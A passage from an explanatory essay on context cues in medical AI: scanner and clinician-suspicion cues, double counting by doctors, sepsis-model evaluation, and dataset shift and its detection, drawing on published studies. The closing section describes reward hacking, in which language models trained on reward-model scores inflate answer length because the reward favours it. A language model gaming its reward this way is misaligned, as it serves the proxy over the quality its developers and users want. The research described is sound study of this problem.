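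Whether the gain survives at a new site seems to depend on what produces the correlation. The link between age and pneumonia comes from how people fall ill, so it should hold in most hospitals. The link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia came from who was admitted there and how researchers labelled the reports. The division between tables and images is probably not the important one. Nastl and Hardt cite a comparison on image collections by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which no method designed for new domains consistently beat ordinary training. They leave open whether their own findings extend to images, and mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals.

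DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on data from other hospitals don't prove that a model relies on signs of disease. For example, chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on seeing a drain could do well at every hospital that treats the condition. Researchers can look for such cues by changing which patients they test the model on or by editing the images. The review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* describes how a hip-fracture model's performance collapsed once researchers balanced the confounding factors. In *RoentMod*, researchers digitally added a single disease to normal chest X-rays, and existing models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases as well.

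## Whether the person reading the output already knows the cue

Even if a context cue holds at every hospital and the model's probabilities are exactly right, a doctor who reads them can still reach a wrong answer. Doctors usually combine a model's output with what they know about the patient, which often includes the cue. A doctor who doesn't realise that the model has already used the cue will use it again, an error called *double counting*.

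### The arithmetic

Suppose a doctor at the first imaginary hospital thinks the model looks only at the lungs. For a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity, the doctor compares the model's 47% with the hospital-wide 25% and concludes that the lungs multiplied the odds by 8/3. But the doctor also knows which machine was used, and so starts from the fixed machine's odds of 1 to 9:

1/9 × 8/3 = 8/27, a probability of 23%.

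For a portable-scanner patient with an opacity, the model's 84% is 16 times the hospital-wide odds. The doctor applies that 16 to the portable machine's own odds of 4 to 6:

4/6 × 16 = 32/3, a probability of 91%.

The 8/3 and the 16 already included the scanner, so the doctor counted it twice. The doctor applied Bayes' rule correctly but misunderstood what the model's number meant.

| Model | Doctor | Portable, opacity | Fixed, opacity |
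|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the scanner | Accepts the output | 84% | 47% |
| Uses the scanner | Adds the scanner again | 91% | 23% |
| Ignores the scanner | Adds the scanner | 84% | 47% |
| Ignores the scanner | Accepts the output | 73% | 73% |

A model that ignores the scanner therefore leads to no extra errors if its reader knows about the scanner and takes it into account. A developer who tests the two models without a reader will conclude that the scanner cue prevents ten errors, but this doctor could have prevented them without the model's help.

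The harm from double counting depends on the cut-off. At 50%, it changes no decisions. At 30%, the doctor stops flagging the 170 fixed-scanner patients with an opacity, which avoids 90 false alarms but misses 80 more cases of pneumonia. At 20%, the doctor flags another 620 people, of whom 540 are well, because double counting raises the estimated risk for portable-scanner patients without an opacity from 13% to 23%.

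### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of overlap in real data. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, and trained networks to predict fracture and 19 other variables from the image alone. The other 19 were facts about the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner used or whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The networks predicted all 20 variables better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner manufacturer and 0.79 for order priority.

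The fracture network had an AUC of 0.78. A model using only the hospital-process data reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that. A model using the image, the patient data and the process data reached 0.91.

Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets to find out whether the network was detecting fractures at all. They matched each of the 207 fracture images with a fracture-free image from a case that was as similar as possible in certain characteristics, so that those characteristics no longer predicted a fracture.

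| What the cases were matched on | AUC of the fracture network |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient data | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital-process data | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with guessing. A radiologist who already knew these facts about a patient would have learned almost nothing from the network's score. Matching on age and sex alone, which a developer might consider a reasonable check, would not have revealed this.

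The network was weak. It had only 572 fracture images to learn from, and the researchers shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase fine cracks in bone. They also retrained only the final stage of a network built for everyday photographs.

Badgeley and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated the matching test on a stronger model, a hip-fracture detector that William Gale and colleagues had built with data from Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures, and first cropped each image to the hip joint at a much higher resolution. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. But an AUC of 0.99 leaves little for a context cue to add, so a doctor who combined this detector's output with the patient's history would count little evidence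 twice.

### What the simulated doctor shows

Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who counts the same evidence twice. They combined the image network's output with the other data using naive Bayes, a method that multiplies pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They compared this method with a model trained on all the data at once, which can learn how the pieces overlap.

| Other data | AUC without the image | Combined as if independent | Combined directly |
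|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and process data | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Both losses are statistically significant but small, and the simulated doctor still did better with the network's output than without it. Taken at face value, this suggests that double counting is a minor problem.

However, double counting can distort probabilities badly while barely changing the ranking of patients, so AUC can miss most of the harm. In the running example, AUC is 0.90 when the doctor combines the evidence correctly, 0.88 when the doctor counts the scanner twice, and 0.70 for the scanner alone. The loss of 0.02 from double counting is about the same as the simulated doctor's, even though double counting halves the probability for fixed-scanner patients with an opacity. Log loss rises from 0.308 to 0.339, almost to the 0.343 of the model that ignores the scanner, so double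 counting removes nearly all of the benefit of using the scanner.

The simulation could also overstate the harm. Naive Bayes treats the patient's age, weight and recent falls as independent of one another too, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the image network. The improvement from 0.87 to 0.90 is puzzling if the network's output contained no information about fractures beyond the recorded data. The image may have filled gaps in the records, since the department was not recorded for about a third of the X-rays. Nobody had yet checked whether real doctors combine evidence this way.

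### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did check. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and drew the cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

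Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each experimental condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers compared all the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

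The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but on average it didn't bring their answers closer to the specialists' verdict, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced that distance by an average of 4.0%. The researchers estimated that optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own judgement would have given an AUC of 0.88.

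The zero average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. By Good's theorem, this shouldn't happen to a perfect Bayesian with correct beliefs, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of what the radiologists were doing instead:

log posterior odds = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

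For a perfect Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also calculated its likelihood ratio as though it were independent of their own reading, by comparing the AI's prediction with the overall base rate. The doctor in the running example makes the same comparison. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading fitted significantly worse.

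Ignoring the overlap can move a reader in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of an abnormality that 20% of patients have, and the AI puts the probability at 30%. That is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would become 87% sure. But the AI examined the same image, and it would probably have given a higher number if the abnormality were as clear as the radiologist thought, so the radiologist should become less sure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the correct update and the update that assumes independence go in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's help moved radiologists further from the specialists' verdict, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

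Giving the AI too little weight doesn't reliably cancel the double counting. If the doctor in the running example knew only the scanner and used the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the doctor would put the fixed-scanner patient with an opacity at 16% instead of the correct 47%, and the portable-scanner patient at 59% instead of 84%. These figures are only illustrative, because the weights come from radiologists who had also read the image.

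The experiment is good evidence that experts neglect overlap, but it doesn't isolate overlap that comes from a context cue. Much of the overlap probably came from the radiologist and the AI seeing the same signs in the lungs. If the AI had been repeating facts from the clinical history, it might have helped less when radiologists had that history, but the researchers found no such difference. They had truthfully told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but this could encourage the mistake in the running example, since an X-ray also contains traces of the scanner that took it.

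The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Readers would have more to gain from a more accurate model, but they would not learn from its accuracy alone which part of its output they already know.

### Cues that record a doctor's suspicion

Some context cues come directly from a doctor's judgement. When a doctor suspects an illness and orders a test, the order enters the patient's record, and a model can learn that patients with such orders are often ill. The person reading the model's output then already knows the cue, because they or a colleague ordered the test.

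Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative the ordering and timing of laboratory tests are, using 272 kinds of test and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having the test ordered at all was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, the hour, the day and the gap since the previous test predicted survival better than the result did.

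The timing of a white blood cell count can predict survival better than the result does. Agniel and colleagues report that 85.4% of patients with a normal count at four in the morning were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at four in the afternoon and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test then is a bad sign whatever the result. They also rarely repeat the test within a day unless they are worried, and survival after a normal count repeated that soon was only 78.9%.

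Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers who model these effects explicitly can learn about a patient's health from them, and someone comparing death rates between hospitals would have good reason to do so. But the doctor who ordered a blood test at four in the morning already knows why. If the order raises the patient's risk score, the increase reflects the doctor's own worry, and a doctor who takes it as confirmation counts that worry twice. The cancer model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* has the same problem, and its developers ran control analyses to measure how much it gained from the pattern of testing.

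### Sepsis alerts

The problem is most serious when a model's whole purpose is to warn doctors of something before they notice it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells American hospitals a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. The inputs to the original version included whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often give because they suspect sepsis.

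Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They repeated the test with different limits on which scores counted.

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
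| Before a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The score of 0.62 comes from the usual test for an early-warning model. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so they already suspected sepsis in many of the patients the model correctly identified. Before any such order, the model gave an alert for only one in five sepsis cases, and only 5% of its alerts were right. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that people judging whether the model helps must consider when in the clinical workflow they are evaluating it.

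The drop may also have occurred because less information exists early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 over the same interval, 0.06 more than the comparison model's. That extra 0.06 may reflect the Epic model's use of doctors' behaviour, and the rest may come from having to predict earlier with less data.

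The scoring method could also have lowered the AUC. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the time limit. Patients without sepsis could have had much more time to reach a high score, which might explain how the AUC fell below 0.5.

Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A spokesperson for Epic replied that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

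Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 for those made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected. When the model correctly predicted sepsis, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. So a sepsis model can provide information that doctors have not yet acted on. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

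This result has a weakness that is hard to avoid. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the label depends partly on doctors' suspicion. The model's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level.

It also matters which order counts as the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports little or no fall in AUC when only scores from before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics were counted. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75 under one common definition of sepsis. A developer who checked only antibiotics could miss this drop.

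### Telling the reader, or having no reader

The simplest remedy is to tell readers what the output already includes. A doctor who knows that the 47% takes account of the scanner can avoid counting the scanner twice and adjust the figure only for information the model lacks. Badgeley and colleagues suggest models that show separately how much of a prediction comes from the image and how much from other data. For the fixed-scanner patient, such a model would report a factor of 8 for the lungs and 1/3 for the scanner. The doctor could then replace the 1/3 if she learned, for example, that the portable machine had been broken that day. This gives the reader both the strength of the evidence and the probability, two things a hospital might want from an image model.

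Developers can apply the remedy only if they know which cues the model uses. The hip-fracture network had learned some information about 19 facts besides the fracture, and a radiologist given a warning label listing them all would still not know how to correct for them.

If no reader will add the cue, the same output can be useful as it stands. Badgeley and colleagues argue that fully automatic systems, such as those proposed for eye disease screening, can benefit from patient and process data whether or not anyone knows they use it. Based on their results, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly.

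Triage is another such use. Suppose the imaginary hospital has a backlog of 2,000 unread X-rays and time to read 380 of them today. Sorting by the model that uses the scanner puts 320 patients with pneumonia in today's batch. The model that ignores the scanner ranks all 550 patients with an opacity equally, so 380 of them chosen at random would include about 276 with pneumonia. Using the scanner therefore gets about 44 more patients with pneumonia an early reading, but every patient from the fixed machine has to wait. A radiologist who treats a place in today's batch as new evidence will still count the scanner twice.

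Cues that come from doctors' suspicion can be harmless for the same reason. Kamran and colleagues say that the sepsis model's scores over the whole stay, which have an AUC of 0.87, are not clinically meaningful. This is true for a doctor at the bedside, but a hospital could still use the scores to estimate from its records which of last year's patients had sepsis, because that estimate doesn't need to warn anyone.

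## How each kind of population change alters the answer

The main change so far has been a second hospital that scans every patient on the fixed machine. Hospitals change in many other ways, and whether a model should use the scanner as a cue depends on which change comes next.

Developers can keep the old disease rates of 40% and 10%, make the model ignore the scanner and start everyone at 25%, or estimate a new rate for each machine from the new patients' images without using their diagnoses. The table shows how many errors each rule makes among 2,000 patients with a 50% cut-off. In every row but the last, opacities still appear in 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones.

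| Change | Old rates | Scanner ignored | New rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 250 | 240 |
| Both disease rates halve | 170 | 225 | 170 |
| Portable patients increase to 1,500 of the 2,000 | 260 | 265 | 260 |
| The scanners swap patient groups | 510 | 250 | 240 |
| Everyone gets a portable scan, 25% ill | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Everyone gets a fixed scan, 25% ill | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| A new fixed machine shows opacities in 20% of well patients | 240 | 340 | 340 |

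When both rates halve, 20% of portable patients and 5% of fixed-scanner patients have pneumonia. With the old rates, the estimated chance of pneumonia given an opacity is 84% for a portable patient, when it is really 67%, and 47% for a fixed-scanner patient, when it is really 30%. Neither error moves an estimate across the cut-off, so the decisions are still right. The model that ignores the scanner does worse because it flags fixed-scanner patients with opacities, of whom 95 are now well and 40 are ill. At a cut-off of 40%, which suits a hospital that considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, using the old rates would lead to flagging those patients too. The errors would then be as bad as 250 false alarms in total, compared with 215 using the new rates.

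If the hospital admits more patients who can't leave their beds, 1,500 might need a portable scan. As long as 40% of patients scanned on the portable machine and 10% of those scanned on the other machine are still ill, a model that uses the scanner can keep its old rates. The 25% starting rate in the model that ignores the scanner is now too low, because 32.5% of all patients are ill.

The scanners would swap patient groups if, for example, the hospital put its fixed machine in the emergency department and used the portable one to screen healthier people elsewhere. With the old rates, the model flags 170 patients scanned on the portable machine, 90 of whom are well, and misses 420 cases of pneumonia. A model that ignores the scanner still makes 250 errors, because the numbers of ill and well patients with opacities haven't changed. With the new rates, the model that uses the scanner flags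 patients on the fixed machine instead and makes 240 errors, as it did before the swap.

If everyone gets a portable scan, all three rules flag the 550 patients with an opacity. The old rates still produce wrong probabilities, 84% instead of 73% for patients with an opacity and 13% instead of 7% for those without. At a cut-off of 10%, where a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the model with the old rates would flag all 2,000 patients and raise 1,500 false alarms. The other two rules' errors would be equivalent to 1,050 false alarms. If everyone gets a fixed scan instead, the results are the same as at the second hospital.

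### When keeping the old rates pays

As long as the disease looks the same as before, using new rates works at least as well as using the old rates or ignoring the scanner. But a hospital may have too few images to estimate new rates, or no record of which machine took each image. It then has to choose between the other two options.

Suppose the scanners either stay as they are or swap, and the chance of a swap is *p*. Ignoring the scanner gives 250 errors either way. The expected number of errors with the old rates is

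240(1 − p) + 510p = 240 + 270p.

This is below 250 only if *p* is below 10/270, or 3.7%. More generally, the break-even chance is

G / (G + L),

where G is the number of errors the cue saves when the old pattern holds and L is the number it adds when the pattern fails. Here G is 10 and L is 260.

The 3.7% break-even chance is specific to this example and changes a lot with the inputs. If 5% of fixed-scanner patients had been ill in training instead of 10%, the cue would have saved 55 errors and the break-even chance would be 17%. If opacities appeared in 90% of ill patients instead of 80%, a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity would have exactly a 50% chance of pneumonia. Flagging such patients would then cause as many errors as not flagging them, so the cue would save nothing and any risk of a swap would be too much.

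The break-even chance of a swap also depends on the cut-off. At a 10% cut-off, where a miss counts as nine false alarms, it is 22%. At cut-offs between 13% and 47% there is no break-even point, because the two models flag the same patients whatever happens to the scanners. Other possible changes also matter. If the disease rates are as likely to halve as to stay the same, then at the 50% cut-off the old rates are worth keeping up to an 11% chance of a swap. A designer who can't estimate that chance can use minimax reasoning, which here favours ignoring the scanner.

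A designer can't estimate this chance from training data alone. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of medical examples that are indistinguishable from the data but need opposite remedies. In one pair, age predicts Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, and a model should use that link because it should hold at any hospital. Race may predict the results of skin biopsies, but only because some patients had worse access to dermatology clinics, so that link might vanish where access is equal. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased place where the model might be used and asking whether the link would persist there. To answer this for the scanner, a designer would need to know whether hospitals will keep using portable machines mainly for patients who can't walk.

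### Types of shift

Researchers classify population shifts by which probabilities stay the same. In label shift, only the base rate of disease changes. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the probability of disease for a given image stays the same.

Increasing the number of portable patients to 1,500 is a covariate shift, because a portable patient with an opacity still has an 84% chance of pneumonia. Halving both rates is close to a label shift, but the share of well patients on the portable machine rises from 40% to 46%. Swapping the scanners changes the relation between cue and condition, so the same image implies a different probability, which machine-learning researchers call *concept shift*. Moving everyone to one machine changes both this relation and the mix of images.

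*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* calls concept shift the most difficult type, yet new rates easily correct the swap. This works because Sun and colleagues' method treats ill and well patients on each machine as four separate classes, which makes every row except the last a label shift. The same change can therefore be hard or easy to correct, depending on whether anyone recorded the cue.

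The new fixed machine is an example of *acquisition shift*, in which the same body produces a different image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes this from *manifestation shift*, in which the disease takes a different form in the body. Developers can sometimes reduce acquisition shift by standardising the brightness and resolution of images, or by translating one machine's images into the style of another's. Castro and colleagues say nobody can correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease has changed.

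They also describe *annotation shift*, in which people would label the same image differently. To check for this risk, they ask whether editing the image could have changed the label. Editing an X-ray would not change a laboratory test result, but it could change a radiologist's report. Re-estimating the base rate makes most sense for labels like the test result, where the disease causes the image. When the label comes from someone reading the image, and staff at a new hospital read images differently, that difference can be mistaken for a different disease rate.

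### When a new machine changes the image

Suppose the imaginary hospital replaces its fixed machine, and the new one shows opacities in 20% of well patients instead of 10%. The disease rates haven't changed. Among the 1,000 fixed-scanner patients, opacities rise from 170 to 260. As with the false opacities in the earlier example, the estimation method counts the whole increase as disease:

(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.229.

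It therefore estimates that 22.9% of these patients have pneumonia, when the true figure is 10%. The model then gives a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity a 70% chance of pneumonia instead of the correct 31%. It flags all 260 such patients, although 180 of them do not have pneumonia. This produces 340 errors, compared with 240 for a hospital that kept the old rates.

The old rates do well here partly by luck, because the model was already ignoring opacities on the fixed machine. If the hospital had replaced the portable machine instead, the old and new rates would each give 300 errors. To fix the model properly, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for some patients scanned on the new machine, so it can measure how often opacities appear in well people.

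### Where the changes come from

New equipment is a well-documented cause. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI system recalled about three times as many women for further tests after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. With a separate cut-off for each software version, it would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe what may be the same upgrade, but they report an increase of about fourfold and say the change in the images was hardly visible to the human eye.

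Their audit suggests that such changes could be common. Among 498 British mammography systems, they found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. X-ray doses on the Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting. The audit didn't test how much each difference affects an AI system.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. At the two live screening services, the system's AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old data. The researchers raised its cut-offs there based on the recall rate, because they didn't yet have follow-up diagnoses. Raising the cut-offs is reasonable if the machines caused the extra recalls, but it could make the system miss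 some cases if more women really had cancer. Cancer was more common among women screened after the adjustment than among those screened before it, so the recall rate alone was not a safe basis for setting the cut-offs.

Changes in who gets scanned can alter the base rate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that after a celebrity's diagnosis, people may seek tests when they have fewer symptoms or none. At the imaginary hospital, a rush of healthier patients could halve both disease rates.

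But referral rules can also change how the disease looks. Jones and colleagues give the example of local rules that send patients for ultrasound at different stages of illness. If looser rules brought in milder pneumonia, with opacities in only 50% of ill patients, the estimation method would then underestimate the rates, giving about 11% and 3% when the true rates are 20% and 5%.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed both the patients and what their symptoms meant. Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. At 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had reduced their patient numbers by 35%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19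 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore roughly doubled. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that the remaining patients may have been sicker or the model's performance may have deteriorated. If the patients were sicker, many of the extra alerts could have been correct. We can't tell from the number of alerts which explanation is right.

Treatment can change the relation too. Finlayson and colleagues mention that statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, have left cardiovascular models miscalibrated. A model that guides treatment can also change the relation if the treatment works. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses to predict who will need hospital care and to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. If the nurses' visits keep some of those patients out of hospital,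 correct predictions will look too high in the records, and a model retrained on those records could wrongly treat these patients as low-risk.

The imaginary hospital could have the opposite problem. Suppose doctors test only the patients the model flags and record everyone else as healthy. With the old rates and a 50% cut-off, the records would show pneumonia in 32% of portable patients and in none of the fixed-scanner patients. Retraining on these records would make the scanner a much stronger cue, although the true rates were still 40% and 10%. An estimate from the unlabelled images would still give 10% for the fixed machine, because the 170 opacities would still be there, so the images would be a better guide than the recorded diagnoses.

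Doctors can also change how they work once they have a model. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that relying on a computer system for mammograms made radiologists less likely to notice disease themselves. If a hospital then used those radiologists' readings as labels, it would be evaluating the model against labels that the model's use had helped make less accurate.

### What hospitals can detect without diagnoses

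Most of the changes in the table can be detected in unlabelled data. When both disease rates halve, the number of opacities falls from 550 to 375. When the scanners swap, the total stays at 550, so a hospital would have to count opacities separately for each scanner to see that they had fallen from 380 to 170 on the portable one and risen from 170 to 380 on the fixed one. A move to all-portable scanning is obvious from the records, though with a 50% cut-off it makes no difference which rule the hospital uses.

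Identifying the cause is harder. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of test. One compares the model's outputs on old and new images, and worked better for changes in disease rates. The other compares general image features learned by a separate network without any diagnoses, and worked better for changes in scanners. On 250 sets of mammograms, comparing outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features detected at least 80% with any trained network.

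When either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new disease rate and resamples the old images to match it. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to the disease rate. If they still differ, something about the images or patients must have changed as well. The method then checks whether the adjustment has removed any difference in the model's outputs. If it has, that counts as evidence that the disease rate changed too.

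Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in disease rate. With 500 images, or 250 sets of mammograms, it identified 89% of scanner changes. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of cases in which the disease rate and the images or patients had both changed. Without further information, it could not distinguish between some changes, such as a change of scanner and a change in the patients' sex.

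At the imaginary hospital, the method might detect the new fixed machine from a change in sharpness but wrongly report a rise in disease as well, because resampling the old images to a 22.9% disease rate would make the number of opacities match. Real models produce a range of scores, which gives the test more to compare. But many of the scanner changes in the experiments barely affected the model's outputs, which makes them easier to distinguish from a change in disease rate than a machine that creates false opacities. Roschewitz and colleagues also created the shifts by resampling existing collections. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, which tested detectors on retinal photographs, recommends testing them next on shifts that a deployed system has encountered.

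Hospital records show that a detectable change isn't always harmful. Clalit noticed in mid-2023 that the values of one blood test had shifted, but the test had little influence on the model's predictions. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive heart test, but the monitoring method found no shift. It did find shifts when one hospital changed how often it performed two other blood tests, and the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The method found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the researchers analyzed the data 14 days at a time. Updating the model whenever the method found a shift improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

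Equipment changes can be simpler to trace. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Staff get automatic alerts when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model. One program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on images from new CT scanners. Staff traced the crashes to very large images and thin slices, and stopped sending such images to the program. Crashes are easy to notice, but if a new machine made healthy lungs look cloudy, the program would keep running normally.

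Unlabelled data can't reveal a change in what a diagnosis means if the patients and images stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues report that hospitals recorded more sepsis after payment rules favoured that diagnosis. Someone has to compare the diagnoses themselves to discover such a change, and check patients against a consistent definition to measure its effect on a model.

Staff should also check some patients whom the model did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal. At the imaginary hospital, some pneumonia leaves no opacity, so staff would also need to confirm the diagnosis by other means. If they checked 100 randomly chosen fixed-scanner patients this way, they would expect to find about ten cases of pneumonia, even though the model's records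 showed none.

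## Context cues in language models and reward models

The pneumonia model cannot affect which machine scans a patient, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its own answers. If training rewards a cue, the language model can learn to produce it. The best-known example is answer length.

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The usual formula is

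P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score more highly.

### How training spoils the cue

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Some may deserve their higher ratings, since a thorough answer takes more words. A reward model that rewards length will then predict people's choices better, just as the scanner helps to predict pneumonia.

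The trouble starts when developers use the scores for training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the language model that this training aims at:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β),

where x is the question, y is an answer, and π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing that answer. β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting behaviour.

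Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reward model predicts that people would choose the longer one two times out of three. The longer answer then scores higher by log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer before training would write the longer one about 99.9% of the time.

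Once nearly every answer is long, length no longer separates good answers from bad ones, but the reward model still rewards it. Similarly, if managers at the first imaginary hospital paid staff according to the pneumonia model's scores, staff could raise the scores by scanning everybody on the portable machine. With the old disease rates, the average predicted chance of pneumonia would rise from 25% to 32.5%, although nobody's health had changed.

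*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, was an early study of the link between reward and answer length. Lamparth and colleagues cite it and later work as evidence that rewards correlate with length and that this makes models wordier. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of one model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments).

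People who would use every predictive cue can defend this reward model as a judge of existing answers, but not as a training target. Good's theorem requires probabilities that are still correct where someone uses them, and Skyrms added that an observation must not change the thing observed. Scoring an existing answer doesn't change it, but training on the scores changes the answers a model gives later.

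If the verdict depends on the task, the same reward model can be sound for predicting readers' choices but a specification failure as a training target, because the designers wanted better answers, not longer ones. Thomson's causal test also gives different verdicts before and after training. Before training, an answer can be long because it is thorough. After training, the reward explains the length, so length is no longer evidence about that particular answer.

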